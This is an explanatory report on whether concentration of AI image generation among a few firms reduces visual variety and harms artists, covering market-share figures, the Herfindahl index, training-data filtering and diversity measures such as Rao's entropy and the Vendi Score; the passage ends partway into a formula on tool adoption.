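# Concentration of AI image generation: effects on variety, artists' markets and visual culture

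## The concern in outline

An image generator is an AI model that makes or edits pictures from a written description or a reference image. These models reached a wide public in 2022, and by September 2026 people were making more than 3 billion images a week with one company's models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Critics argue that a handful of suppliers now produce a large share of the world's new pictures, and that this leads to less visual variety, less work for artists and a more uniform visual culture. Some parts of this argument could be wrong without weakening the others much.

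An episode from the spring of 2025 illustrates most parts of the concern. On 25 March OpenAI released image generation in its model GPT-4o. Its *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) announced this as the default image generator in the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, for free and paying users. Within days people were uploading family photographs and old internet jokes and asking for them in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio co-founded by Hayao Miyazaki that made *My Neighbor Totoro* and *Spirited Away*. *Inside the history of ChatGPT's viral Studio Ghibli-style images* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) described a man near Aachen who turned a photograph of his cat into a Ghibli-style picture and thought of hanging it on the wall. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, changed his profile picture to a Ghibli-style portrait. By OpenAI's count, reported in OODA Loop's *ChatGPT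 users have generated over 700M images since last week, OpenAI says*, 130 million users made more than 700 million images, in all styles, in little over a week.

O'Brien and Parvini reported that OpenAI's generator already refused requests for the style of a living artist, but that the company permitted "broader studio styles". Miyazaki was alive and, at 84, still Studio Ghibli's central figure, so the distinction was thin. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, writing as reservoirsamples, defended the launch policy as a move away from blanket refusals and towards preventing real-world harm.

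Japanese animators' reactions varied. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) reports that Megumi Ishitani, a director on the anime series *One Piece*, called the images unauthorised and objected that they treat Ghibli "so cheaply". Many people also shared a 2016 clip in which Miyazaki speaks of "an insult to life itself". He was reacting to a demonstration of a writhing body that dragged itself along by its head, which made him think of a friend with a disability. He added that he would never wish to use the technology in his work, but the clip is poor evidence of what he thinks about image generators. His son Goro, the studio's managing director, spoke to the news agency AFP days before the release. The Star's *AI coming for anime but Ghibli's Miyazaki irreplaceable, son says* (2025) reports that he would not have been surprised to see a film made wholly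 by AI within two years, left open whether anyone would want to watch it, and thought new technology might bring out unexpected talent. In 2026 he said the studio was not "feeling negative, about AI technology itself", according to Cartoon Brew's *Studio Ghibli On Its Next Film, AI, Miyazaki's Successor*.

The huge number of Ghibli pictures looked alike because people asked for the same style. GPT-4o could produce many other styles. *An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities* (2025) compared it with two rival generators on styles including Monet, Van Gogh, Pixar and cubism, and found it the strongest across them. The episode is therefore weak evidence that generators have a narrow range, and better evidence that one firm's launch and its rule about studio styles can shape what a very large number of people make in the same week.

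### How an image generator works

The companies with the most users publish little about how they build their models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), which covers its current model, lists public internet data, data from partners, and material from users and trainers as sources. It mentions "rigorous filtering" but gives no further detail. Teams that release their models openly, such as the Chinese company Alibaba with Qwen-Image, explain far more, so most of what outsiders know comes from them.

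Training starts from pictures with captions. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes billions of such pairs. About 55 per cent fall into a broad "nature" category that also takes in objects, cities and food, 27 per cent are design and art, 13 per cent show people, and the rest are images of text that the team rendered itself. The training program takes a picture x₀ (in compressed form) and some random noise x₁, and mixes them:

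x_t = t·x₀ + (1 − t)·x₁, with t between 0 and 1.

During training, the model receives the mixture and the caption and predicts x₀ − x₁, the direction from the noise to the picture. After enough training, it can start from pure noise, at t = 0, and move step by step to a picture that fits a caption that was not in its training data. Some other generators build an image piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence.

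Developers also discard many images from their training data. Qwen-Image uses seven stages of filtering. Early stages remove broken files, duplicates and images that are blurred, too dark, too bright or too saturated. A later one removes images with poor composition or little visual appeal, and at the end the team keeps only the best-looking images within each category. To train *LLaDA-Image*, an open model from the Chinese group Inclusion AI, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) discard every image that scores below 60 on an automatic measure of aesthetic quality. Rules like these remove many bad photographs, and presumably some images that their makers meant to be harsh, cluttered or ugly.

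Filtering training data more heavily does not always serve developers' own purposes. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes an early experiment with an additional filter that kept 43 per cent of about 1.18 billion records. Overall quality fell, the score for rendering text dropped from 0.52 to 0.12, and the developers went back to the broader data. Those scores do not measure variety, but the decision shows that developers choose how broad their training data is.

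The Qwen team next tunes its model on images that are clear, bright, richly detailed and photorealistic, and then tunes it to human preferences. The model makes several pictures for one prompt from different random starting points, people pick the best and the worst, and further training pushes the model towards pictures like the best and away from pictures like the worst. OpenAI wrote of "aggressive post-training" for GPT-4o, which probably includes something similar. If the people picking share a taste, the model drifts towards it, which affects everyone who uses the model, for better or worse.

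The user writes a prompt describing what the picture should show. The generator uses new random noise for each request, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time, though how much the pictures differ is disputed.

A prompt always leaves some choices to the model. Someone who types "a lake at dusk" has not specified the viewpoint, the weather, or whether the image should be a photograph or a woodcut. The model's default is whatever it supplies when the user leaves such a choice open. Jolin (2026), in *Eyes wide shut*, traces one default with the help of Leonardo Impett, who works on machine learning and culture at Cambridge. In 2012 researchers collected 250,000 photographs from DPChallenge, a website where hobbyists rate one another's pictures, to teach computers what people like to look at. Landscapes with wildly saturated skies did well there. The collection later became part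 of the data behind Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, and so, on this account, the hobbyists' taste became the model's default for lakes. The article offers no experiment to confirm the link, so it is best read as an illustration of how a default could arise.

*An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses "default" more narrowly, for the stock pictures that Midjourney produces when a prompt is vague and contains terms it does not recognize. These pictures appear daily in real use and may leave users less satisfied. Some choices can also be built into the app around a model. According to OpenAI's *New ChatGPT Images is here*, ChatGPT has dozens of preset filters and prompts, which the company updates to follow trends. Since September 2026 it has also had templates for posters and flyers.

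### The premises

With that much machinery in place, the concern can be set out as five premises.

1. The sources are few. A source is whatever one counts as a single origin of images: a company, a model, or a component that several models share.
2. Each source's output is narrow, so that two pictures from the same source tend to resemble each other.
3. Users accept the defaults and seldom push the model away from them.
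4. Human artists lose work to generated images, and some of them leave.
5. Later models and later tastes build on the result.

If all five hold, collective diversity keeps falling. Collective diversity is how much the images in a whole population differ from one another, regardless of how novel any one of them is. Homogenisation is a fall in collective diversity, over time or against a stated baseline.

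Each premise can be false while the others are true. A hundred firms could share the market evenly and still produce similar pictures if they all trained on the same photographs and tuned their models to the same taste. Conversely, one firm could supply the whole market without reducing variety if its model responded to "a lake" with lakes in every style of painting. The degree of concentration also depends on whether one counts companies or components. Chen and colleagues trained their own generator from scratch, but they took the component that compresses images from Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 model and used Alibaba's Qwen models to write the captions, so they are a new source by company but only partly new by component.

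The argument can also fail when users specify what they want, as they did with Ghibli-style images, because a model's strong house style then does little to reduce the variety of images. Those users all wanted the same thing because it was in fashion, which can happen even when a model can produce many styles. Illustrators can lose commissions even if generated images are varied and come from many suppliers, because the images are cheaper and faster to produce. They can also keep their commissions when generated images are dull, if clients care who made the picture.

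Developers can partly control whether later models learn from AI-generated images. The Qwen team deliberately excludes images made by other AI models from its training data, and 98 per cent of LLaDA-Image's training images are real. This keeps similar images from making later output more similar through training data. Similarity could still grow through taste, because filtering training data does not control what viewers get used to.

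The premises may still influence one another, but evidence for one is not evidence for the next. If artists leave, for example, there is less new human work to train on, and a firm with few rivals may feel little pressure to widen its model's range.

### Three claims in one

People who worry about the concentration of AI image generation often make three claims together: that cheap generated images do harm, that images are becoming more alike, and that having few suppliers makes either of these worse. Each claim needs different evidence.

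Take Karla Ortiz, an artist who is suing several makers of image generators and who told O'Brien and Parvini that the Ghibli trend was exploitation. Her complaint is about harm. It would be just as strong if fifty companies had released the tool, and just as strong if no two of the pictures had looked alike. To test a claim of that kind one compares artists who face the competition with artists who do not. Kim and colleagues did this on Pixiv, a Japanese platform for anime-style art, and found that illustrators cut their uploads by 10.1 per cent, relative to comic artists, after a generator called NovelAI came out. NovelAI belongs to none of the large AI companies, so the harm evidently does not need a giant. (It ran on Stable Diffusion, which other services shared, and anyone who counts by component will want to add that.)

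Measuring likeness is a separate task that requires a collection of images, an agreed way to compare them and a baseline. Elgammal (2026), in *'Visual elevator music'*, reports an experiment in which Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau ran a text-to-image model and an image-to-text model in a loop. Whatever the starting prompt, the pictures soon settled into cityscapes, grand buildings and pastoral scenery. One run began with a prime minister under pressure and ended in an empty formal room. The finding concerns likeness and how the models behave without human intervention. The experiment did not examine the number of suppliers or anyone's income.

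The claim about few suppliers is the hardest to test because it requires a comparison with a hypothetical world that has the same cheap images and the same users but more firms. More firms might even produce less variety. Rivals seeking the same preference ratings could converge on one look, while a single dominant firm might find it profitable to serve many tastes.

### Who presses the concern, and who doubts it

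Artists' organisations mostly raise concerns about harm to artists. *Why Japan's animation industry has embraced AI* (Lee, 2025) reports that in a 2023 Arts Workers Japan survey of nearly 27,000 respondents, 94 per cent were worried about copyright and about 60 per cent about their jobs. In October 2025 CODA, an association of Japanese rights holders, wrote to OpenAI about the video generator Sora 2 and asked it not to train on members' work without permission, but the letter did not mention variety.

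Media theorists are more concerned with how alike the images are. Eryk Salvaggio, who works on AI images at Cambridge, told Jolin that a hundred generated pictures of one thing cluster around its most common representation rather than reflecting the spread in the data. Some economists, including Kim and colleagues, have measured losses to human creators, but they also say AI could speed up some creators' work and bring more visitors to the sites where artists show it.

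The computer scientist Elgammal, who runs an art and AI laboratory at Rutgers University, holds that cultural stagnation is already happening, a much stronger claim than a closed loop of two models can support. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, explicitly attributes homogenisation partly to a handful of large providers and partly to firms' preference for systems that others have already proved. *Dream machine* (2026), on the creative economy, warns of a "technological monoculture", a comparison with farming that needs to be tested separately.

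Some doubters make animation for a living. Hiroshi Kawakami's studio, K&K Design, now uses AI to finish a five-second clip in a day instead of a week. He told Lee that AI plays a supporting role and cannot replace human visual judgement, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Roland Kelts, who writes on anime and teaches at Waseda University, sees AI filling gaps in an industry that is short of young animators and pays them badly, and does not think it threatens Japanese creativity. Others, as Elgammal acknowledges, argue that photography did not kill painting and that people still decide what to keep. Elgammal replies that no earlier technology summarised, regenerated and ranked cultural works millions of times a day using the same built-in assumptions about what is typical.

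## How few sources there are, and how to count them

The first of the five premises, that there are few sources, is harder to check than it looks, even though it only calls for counting. Each company chooses which totals to publish and in what units, and the result also depends heavily on what one counts as a source.

### How many images

People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). The figure includes ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the API, which other firms use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. Eight weeks earlier, in September, OpenAI reported more than 3 billion. The increase is up to a third, but part of it may come from counting more products, because in September OpenAI mentioned only ChatGPT and the API.

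Google reports a running total instead. In May 2026, its chief executive told developers that people had made more than 50 billion images with Nano Banana, the company's family of image generators (Pichai 2026, *I/O 2026*). The first Nano Banana model came out in late August 2025, so the average was about 1.3 billion images a week. The rate in May was probably well above that, since people made only about 200 million images in the first week after launch, according to a team at Google (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues 2026, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*).

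Comparable totals for Midjourney, Adobe, Meta and the Chinese developers are hard to find. Aigazine gives 2025 adoption rates of 74 per cent for Google's Gemini, 18 per cent for Adobe's Firefly and 17 per cent for Midjourney. These add up to more than 100 per cent because people use several tools. The rates measure how many people use a tool at all, so someone who opens Firefly twice a year counts as much as someone who works in it every day.

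An older estimate shows how fast the ranking can change. In 2023, TweakTown's *AI has produced more images in 1 year than cameras have* reported researchers' figures of 12.5 billion images from Stable Diffusion and 964 million from Midjourney. The researchers said they had extrapolated from available data. If the figures were even roughly right, the biggest source of generated images three years ago was a model that anyone could download and run, and that no company controlled after its release. The largest published totals today belong to two companies that keep their image models on their own servers.

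### Made, published and seen

PetaPixel's *The Number of Photos Taken in 2025* (2025) cites an estimate by the website Photutorial that people would take about 2.1 trillion photographs that year, or 40 billion a week. At that rate, OpenAI's users make roughly one image for every ten photographs taken worldwide.

The photograph count is uncertain. byThom's *The Numbers Don't Add Up* criticises an earlier Photutorial article for giving 1.2 trillion images for 2021 when one of its own sources had 1.12 trillion. PetaPixel's article also contains a small error. Its figure of 5.3 billion photographs a day works out to 1.9 trillion a year, which is the estimate for 2024. Errors of this size would not materially change a ratio of about one to ten.

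Many pictures are never published, and published pictures often go unseen. According to Photutorial, Google Images indexes 136 billion of the 14.3 trillion photographs in existence, or about one in a hundred.

The best evidence on generated images comes from Tucker-Ray and colleagues, who analysed 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people used Nano Banana. No researcher looked at a picture or a prompt. Software grouped the conversations by topic and added statistical noise to the results so that nobody could learn anything about a single conversation. The conversations contained 5.2 million prompts, about two and a half each, so many of the images were drafts that the next image replaced. People threw the result away and asked again with nearly the same prompt most often in Cambodia, where this happened in 21 per cent of conversations. The method cannot show whether anyone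 shared a picture afterwards.

Many of these images also began as photographs. People asked Nano Banana to put a shoe on a white background, repair an old family picture or dress them in a Brazil football shirt. A photograph of a shoe with a new background belongs in the totals for both photographs and generated images, and it may not support either side of an argument about who supplies the world's pictures.

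How much AI imagery people actually come across is a separate question, and researchers have measured it only in part. For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) searched TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025, using 13 hashtags such as #health, #history and #trump, and judged the top 30 results by hand. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, still or moving. On Instagram they found only 13 such posts. Accounts that specialise in automated posting had produced more than 80 per cent of the AI material in the TikTok results, which shows concentration among publishers rather than generators. The researchers warn that a few days and a few hashtags cannot represent a whole platform, and the data are now a year and a half old.

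*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a much larger survey of text, sampled more than 5 million web pages and estimated that nearly 25 per cent contained AI-generated text by August 2026. The share was highest and grew fastest among the pages least central in the web's network of links, and was lowest among the most central. Images may not follow the same pattern, but if they do, the number of generated images would overstate how often people see one.

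### The Herfindahl index

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl index. One takes each supplier's share of the market, squares it and adds up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A single supplier gives H = 1, and n suppliers of equal size give H = 1/n. The inverse, 1/H, is easier to interpret because it is the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same value, so an index of 0.25 corresponds to four. Because the index squares each share, large shares make up nearly all of the total. A supplier with 1 per cent of the market adds only 0.0001, so missing data on small suppliers changes the index very little, provided they really are small.

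One of the few public sets of shares for image generators comes from OpenRouter, a service through which developers can reach many companies' models with one account. In June 2026 the three most used image models there had 40.7, 28.8 and 19.6 per cent of usage. All three were Google's. Counting each model as a source gives

0.407² + 0.288² + 0.196² = 0.166 + 0.083 + 0.038 ≈ 0.29,

and the remaining 10.9 per cent could add 0.012 at most. If one counts companies instead, Google's three shares go together before the squaring:

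(0.407 + 0.288 + 0.196)² = 0.891² ≈ 0.79.

The true figure is a little higher, since other companies' shares add something and Google may also have had part of the remainder. The same traffic can therefore look like a market of three or four equal suppliers or like something close to a monopoly, depending on how sources are grouped. Combining two sources with shares a and b always raises the index, because (a + b)² is larger than a² + b² by 2ab. Any single figure for concentration therefore depends on what was counted as a source.

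By the autumn the shares had changed. OpenRouter (2026) recorded that 47.5 per cent of image requests in the week beginning 26 October went to Google, 28.3 to OpenAI, 8.6 to Meta, 3.8 to the Chinese company ByteDance and 3.5 to Black Forest Labs, the maker of FLUX. A week earlier, Google's share was 43.3 per cent and OpenAI's was 33.2.

| Usage on OpenRouter | Herfindahl index | Equal-sized suppliers with the same index |
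|---|---|---|
| June 2026, by model | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| June 2026, by company | at least 0.79 | 1.3 at most |
| Late October 2026, ten most used models | 0.15 | 6.8 |
| Week of 19 October 2026, by company | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| Week of 26 October 2026, by company | 0.32 | 3.2 |

Much of the change probably comes from the launch of the two GPT-Image-2.5 models, Flare and Sunburst. They did not exist in June, and by late October they received about a quarter of the requests that went to the ten most used models. Some of the change may come from a difference in measurement. OpenRouter's *Image Generation Models* ranks by tokens, the small units of data that a model reads and writes, while the October market shares count requests. The two measures are hard to compare, especially since some image models charge by the picture or by the megapixel.

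The shares also change sharply from week to week. Requests to Black Forest Labs rose 83 per cent in one week and fell 15 per cent the next. A handful of large customers could cause such swings.

### What OpenRouter leaves out

OpenRouter says its rankings show only traffic that passes through its own service and leave out requests that a user or an app keeps private. They don't measure users or spending. According to OpenRouter's *Data API* documentation, its published data also exclude private models and customers who have asked for nothing to be stored.

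The larger gap is that OpenRouter's data leaves out everybody who types a request into ChatGPT or Gemini. In late October, the three OpenAI models in OpenRouter's top ten received about 2.7 million requests in a week. If each request produced one image, that is less than a thousandth of OpenAI's 4 billion images. OpenRouter's users are mostly developers, who can switch from one company's model to another by changing a line of code. This should lead them to use a wider range of companies than the public does, yet in June almost nine tenths of their usage went to one company.

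People who run a model on their own computers do not appear either. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, makes this objection to a report on language models by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The report found that small models were losing share, but the post argues that such models suit people's own machines, where OpenRouter does not record their use. The objection also applies to image generators, probably with more force, because much of the early output came from Stable Diffusion, which people can run themselves.

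### Fourteen models per business

Andreessen Horowitz has also publicised the main evidence that image generation is not concentrated. *The State of Generative Media 2026* (Li and Moore, 2026) summarises a report by fal, which runs more than 600 image, video and audio models for paying customers. Businesses that use such models in their products use a median of 14, whereas three companies receive 89 per cent of business spending on language models.

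Both firms gain if people believe this. fal sells access to many models through one connection, which is of little use to anyone who needs only one model. Andreessen Horowitz, where Li and Moore work, has invested in fal, and the two call its staff "our friends". The sample is skewed the same way, because a business satisfied with OpenAI's generator can buy directly from OpenAI and doesn't need fal.

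The median of 14 models may well be accurate, but it may show less than it seems to. It covers video as well as images, and Li and Moore explain that a finished picture often passes through several models, with one generating it, another removing the background, a third enlarging it and a fourth adjusting the colours. Perhaps only the first has much influence on what the picture shows. The median also doesn't show how evenly a business divides its images among models. A business that made 87 per cent of its images with one model and 1 per cent with each of 13 others would use 14 models and have an index of 0.76. If it used all 14 equally, the index would be 0.07.

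The fal report does show that professional buyers can switch between models easily, and that they do. Li and Moore describe customers who use fast, inexpensive models such as FLUX for thumbnails and pay more for Nano Banana Pro when an advertisement has to look polished. Such a company is not stuck with one source, even if it uses one for most of its pictures.

### Open-weight models and add-ons

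FLUX and Qwen-Image complicate every count because their developers have released open-weight versions. Anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, and run or alter them. A company can withdraw a model from its own app for everyone at once, but it cannot withdraw weights that thousands of people have already copied.

Users of open-weight models restyle them with small add-ons, usually of a type called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. The method leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction to them. Suppose that one layer of the model multiplies its input by W, a grid of numbers with 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns. Training produces two thin grids, B with 3,000 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 3,000 columns, and the layer then uses

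W + BA

in place of W. The two thin grids hold 96,000 numbers between them, against 9 million in W. That is little enough for a hobbyist with some dozens of example pictures and a good graphics card to train, and the resulting file is small enough to pass around. One add-on might teach the model a brand's packaging, another a particular character's face or a way of inking.

Li and Moore report that businesses are moving towards open models because a firm that needs the same character or product to look right in a million pictures has to adjust the model on its own data, and sellers of closed models rarely allow much of that. They also say that FLUX and Qwen's editing model narrowed the quality gap with closed models during 2025 faster than anyone expected.

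It is hard to say how many sources an open model with a thousand add-ons represents. It is one source if we count companies or base models, but it could be hundreds if we count by the look of the images, although an add-on trained on someone's line work will leave many of the base model's other tendencies in place. The question matters less than it did in 2023 if most people have moved to closed models, but no one has usage figures for models run on private machines, so the size of that move is a guess.

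### Where the sources are few

**Companies.** The premise holds fairly well for the general public. A rough calculation from published totals puts OpenAI at 4 billion images a week and Google at its old average of 1.3 billion. The index would be 0.63 if nobody else made any images, and 0.20 if all other generators made another 4 billion, split among so many suppliers that none had a noticeable share. Google's current rate is surely higher than 1.3 billion, but doubling or tripling it leaves the index between 0.2 and 0.6. The public therefore relies on the equivalent of two to five equal suppliers, unless the unmeasured part of the market, in China or on private machines, is much larger than OpenAI's output. Developers rely on the equivalent of about three, judging by the October figures, though the shares change quickly.

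Counting models makes the market look more open than it is. The top ten models in OpenRouter's late-October ranking include five called Nano Banana and three called GPT Image. OpenAI released Flare and Sunburst on the same day, and presents Sunburst as adding extra precision to the same improvements. Such closely related models presumably share much of their training, so it would be odd to count them as independent sources when asking whether pictures look alike. Counting company names can also overstate the number of sources. OpenAI's September announcement lists Higgsfield AI, which makes tools for video and advertising, as an early customer for Flare, so a picture from one of Higgsfield's tools may come from an OpenAI model.

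**Shared data, filters and components.** The premise is plausible at this layer, but nobody can put a number on it. Some of the sharing is on record, as with NovelAI and LLaDA-Image. Grouping companies by the components they share can raise the index a lot and never lowers it. If ten companies each have a tenth of the market, the index is 0.10. If six of them build on the same base model, the index by base model is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40. Whether the real market resembles this depends on what OpenAI and Google train on and how they filter it, and neither publishes enough to tell. Even a count by component would miss the overlap between companies that had separately collected much the same public pictures.

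**Apps.** The premise is strongest here, since most people never choose a model. Whoever asks ChatGPT for a picture gets OpenAI's current generator, and whoever asks the Gemini app gets Nano Banana. Pichai said in May that the Gemini app had more than 900 million monthly users and that 13 Google products had over a billion users each. At the same event Google announced Pics, an image tool built on Nano Banana, for subscribers to its office software. Adobe has a similar advantage with Firefly, which is built into programs designers already use. A phone maker or a design service such as Canva has the same kind of power when it decides whether to build in one generator or let people choose among several.

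An app also gives its users ready-made ideas. Business Today reported that people in India had made more than a billion images in less than a month after ChatGPT Images 2.0 came out, and listed the prompt formats behind the boom, including golden-hour photo collages, tiny 3D versions of oneself, sticker packs and underwater portraits. Since September, OpenAI has let people attach the prompt to a picture they share, so that friends can run it on their own photographs. Users don't have to follow these suggestions, and people copied one another's pictures long before ChatGPT. But when one company replaces the model or the suggestions in its app, hundreds of millions of people get the new version in the same week. Far fewer developers choose among models on OpenRouter or fal.

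## How variety is measured, and when fewer sources reduce it

The public gets its generated images from the equivalent of two to five equal suppliers, but that figure doesn't show how alike the images are. Working out how concentration affects variety requires a measure of variety and a way to relate it to the Herfindahl index. Ecologists have long used suitable measures for species, which can be related to the index with a few lines of algebra.

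### Novelty, output and diversity

Collective diversity is different from novelty, which is how far an image departs from what came before it. *One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026), a study of websites that students built with AI, illustrates the difference with an imagined population of one outlier and ninety-nine near-duplicates. The outlier may be very novel, but the population has little diversity.

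Variety is also distinct from the number of images. Suppose ten illustrators in a town each make one poster, each with a different design. If someone draws a poster at random, puts it back and draws again, the chance of getting two different designs is 90 per cent. If each illustrator prints a hundred copies, the town has a hundred times as many posters, but the chance is still 90 per cent.

Now suppose that a generator supplies 900 of the town's 1,000 posters, all from one template, and the illustrators supply ten each. One illustrator has also come up with a design unlike anything seen before. The town has more posters than it started with, more designs (eleven instead of ten) and a real novelty. But the chance of drawing two different designs has fallen to

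1 − (0.9² + 10 × 0.01²) = 1 − 0.811 = 0.189,

or about 19 per cent.

### The average difference between two images

Ecologists call this chance the Gini–Simpson index. If design i has a share pᵢ of all posters, the index is 1 − Σpᵢ², and the sum is the Herfindahl formula applied to designs instead of companies. *Information as Distinctions* (2013) shows where it comes from. The shares add up to 1, so their sum multiplied by itself is also 1, and it splits into two parts:

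1 = Σ pᵢ² + Σ pᵢpⱼ (for i ≠ j).

The first part is the chance that two random draws match and the second is the chance that they differ.

The index has an obvious weakness for pictures, because it counts any two designs as either the same or completely different. A lake in watercolour and a lake in oils count as no more alike than a lake and a wiring diagram. In 1982 the statistician C. R. Rao replaced this yes-or-no comparison with a graded difference dᵢⱼ, which is 0 for identical items and larger for less similar ones:

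D = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ.

This is Rao's quadratic entropy, the expected difference between two individuals chosen at random, as *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) explains. If every dᵢⱼ between different designs is 1, it becomes the Gini–Simpson index again. Two populations can be spread over their types with equal evenness and still have different values of D. For example, *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) notes that a community of very similar species has less diversity in Rao's sense than a community of very different ones. From here on, collective diversity means D, the expected difference between two images drawn at random.

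Somebody still has to supply the differences. For images, researchers usually compute an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for an image, so that similar images lie close together. They then turn the distance between two embeddings into a difference. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, use

difference = 1 − exp(−distance² / σ²),

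where σ is the median distance in their collection. Identical items get 0, a pair at the median distance gets 0.63, and very distant pairs approach 1. To check the measure, they asked three people to sort batches of 20 answers to a creative task into groups with the same idea. Over ten batches, the number of groups and the measured diversity had a correlation of 0.98. That is a very good match, but the items were short texts and came from only two tasks.

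### Effective numbers and the Vendi Score

An average difference (D) of 0.9 is hard to picture. As with the Herfindahl index, one can convert it into an effective number, which is the number of equally common and completely different designs that would give the same value. If differences run from 0 to 1, the effective number is 1/(1 − D). The ten illustrators had an effective number of 10. After the generator arrived, the town had eleven designs but an effective number of 1.2. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) describes this conversion for graded differences.

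The conversion also brings out a weakness in the average difference. Going from 10 equal designs to 20 raises D only from 0.90 to 0.95, and 100 designs give 0.99. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, criticise the average for this and propose a measure that is itself an effective number. The calculation starts by comparing every pair of images in a collection of n, which gives a table K of similarities from 0 to 1. One then divides the table by n and finds its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which are never negative and add up to 1. Roughly speaking, each large eigenvalue corresponds to a separate group of similar images. The score is

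Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

Two identical pictures of a lake and two identical pictures of a cat, with no similarity between lake and cat, have eigenvalues of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 and a score of 2. Two pictures with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of about 1.75.

The Vendi Score can detect variety that the average difference misses. Suppose two pictures have a similarity of 1 if they share both subject and medium, 0.5 if they share one of these, and 0 otherwise. One collection contains equal numbers of lake photographs and cat woodcuts. Another contains equal numbers of lake photographs, lake woodcuts, cat photographs and cat woodcuts. The average difference is 0.5 in both, but the Vendi Score is 2 for the first collection and 2.8 for the second.

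Effective numbers still depend on the method. Boussioux and colleagues measured 73 homepages that graduate students built, each for a different business, in a course that rewarded original design. A version of the Vendi Score gave 12 effective designs. Sorting the pages into clusters gave 8 or 6, depending on how much weight the largest cluster received. The number of clusters ranged from 3 to 12 as the researchers changed the settings. They had no comparable set of websites made without AI, so these numbers are not evidence that the AI tool narrowed the designs.

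Measures of variety can give odd results. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, place 16 points in a square. If the points sit in four piles at the corners, their average distance is 0.91, but if they cover the square evenly it is only 0.71, although the even spread is plainly more varied. The Vendi Score can also mislead. In one example with three points on a circle, moving one of them further from the other two lowered the score from 1.941 to 1.916. Mironov and Prokhorenkova say a good measure should rise when items move apart, penalise duplicates, and change smoothly. None of the existing measures they examined does all three. They constructed two that do, but these take far too long to compute for all but small collections.

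Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, advise against measuring diversity by the average distance between pairs of items. They tested 21 measures on collections, varying one thing at a time: the number of categories, how evenly items were spread over them, or how far apart the categories were. Several measures put the collections in the right order more reliably than the average distance did. The tests used simulated data and sentences from Wikipedia, so the ranking of the measures may differ for pictures.

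The average difference is still the best starting point for studying concentration, because it can be divided exactly into a part from same-source pairs and a part from different-source pairs. Friedman and Dieng show that the Vendi Score can also be split by group, but only when items from different groups have nothing in common, which is never true of images from different generators.

### What embeddings capture and miss

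All of these measures inherit the strengths and blind spots of the embedding they use. Two of the most common families of embedding models are CLIP, which was trained on pictures paired with text, and DINO, which was trained on pictures alone. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) collected pairs of images that one model rated as very similar and the other did not. CLIP tended to group images by the objects or text in them, even when the style differed, while DINO was more sensitive to colour schemes. *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) found that CLIP mostly grouped photographs of dogs by posture and DINOv2 by breed. A set of photographs of standing dogs of twenty breeds would therefore be rated as more uniform using CLIP than using DINOv2.

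The concern about image generators is mostly about style, which CLIP is weak at recognising. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues, 2025) tested it on about 1,500 works from the National Gallery of Art in Washington. One version matched a work to a summary of its description at the first attempt 81 per cent of the time, but named the right style first only 46 per cent of the time. Many of the errors were between neighbouring styles, such as Impressionism and Post-Impressionism, so the second figure is less bad than it sounds. Even so, a diversity score based on CLIP could be high for a thousand images of different subjects in the same golden light, which is the kind of sameness critics complain about.

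People judge variety more accurately when they are told which attribute to compare. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) showed people two sets of images and asked which was more diverse. When the question named no attribute, people matched the expected answer 30 per cent of the time for sets of four images and 27 per cent for sets of eight, no better than chance. Naming the attribute, such as the material of a chair, raised this to 83 and 53 per cent. Asking people to count the different kinds first raised the figure for sets of eight to 78 per cent. A question about whether pictures are more alike is therefore incomplete unless it specifies an attribute, such as subject, colour or style. With the best choice of embedding, the Vendi Score agreed with people's judgements about 65 per cent of the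 time, and about 80 per cent when the two generators differed more.

### One tool and a growing share of users

Nguyen and colleagues use the average difference to describe what happens as people take up one AI tool. Suppose a share x of people use the tool and the rest work alone. Then

D(x) = (1 − x)² · D_H + x² · D_A + 2x(1 − x) · D_HA.

The formula follows from drawing two works at random. Both come from people working alone with probability (1 − x)², and two such works differ by D_H on average. Both come from users of the tool with probability x², and these differ by D_A on average. One comes from each group with probability 2x(1 − x), and these differ by D_HA on average.

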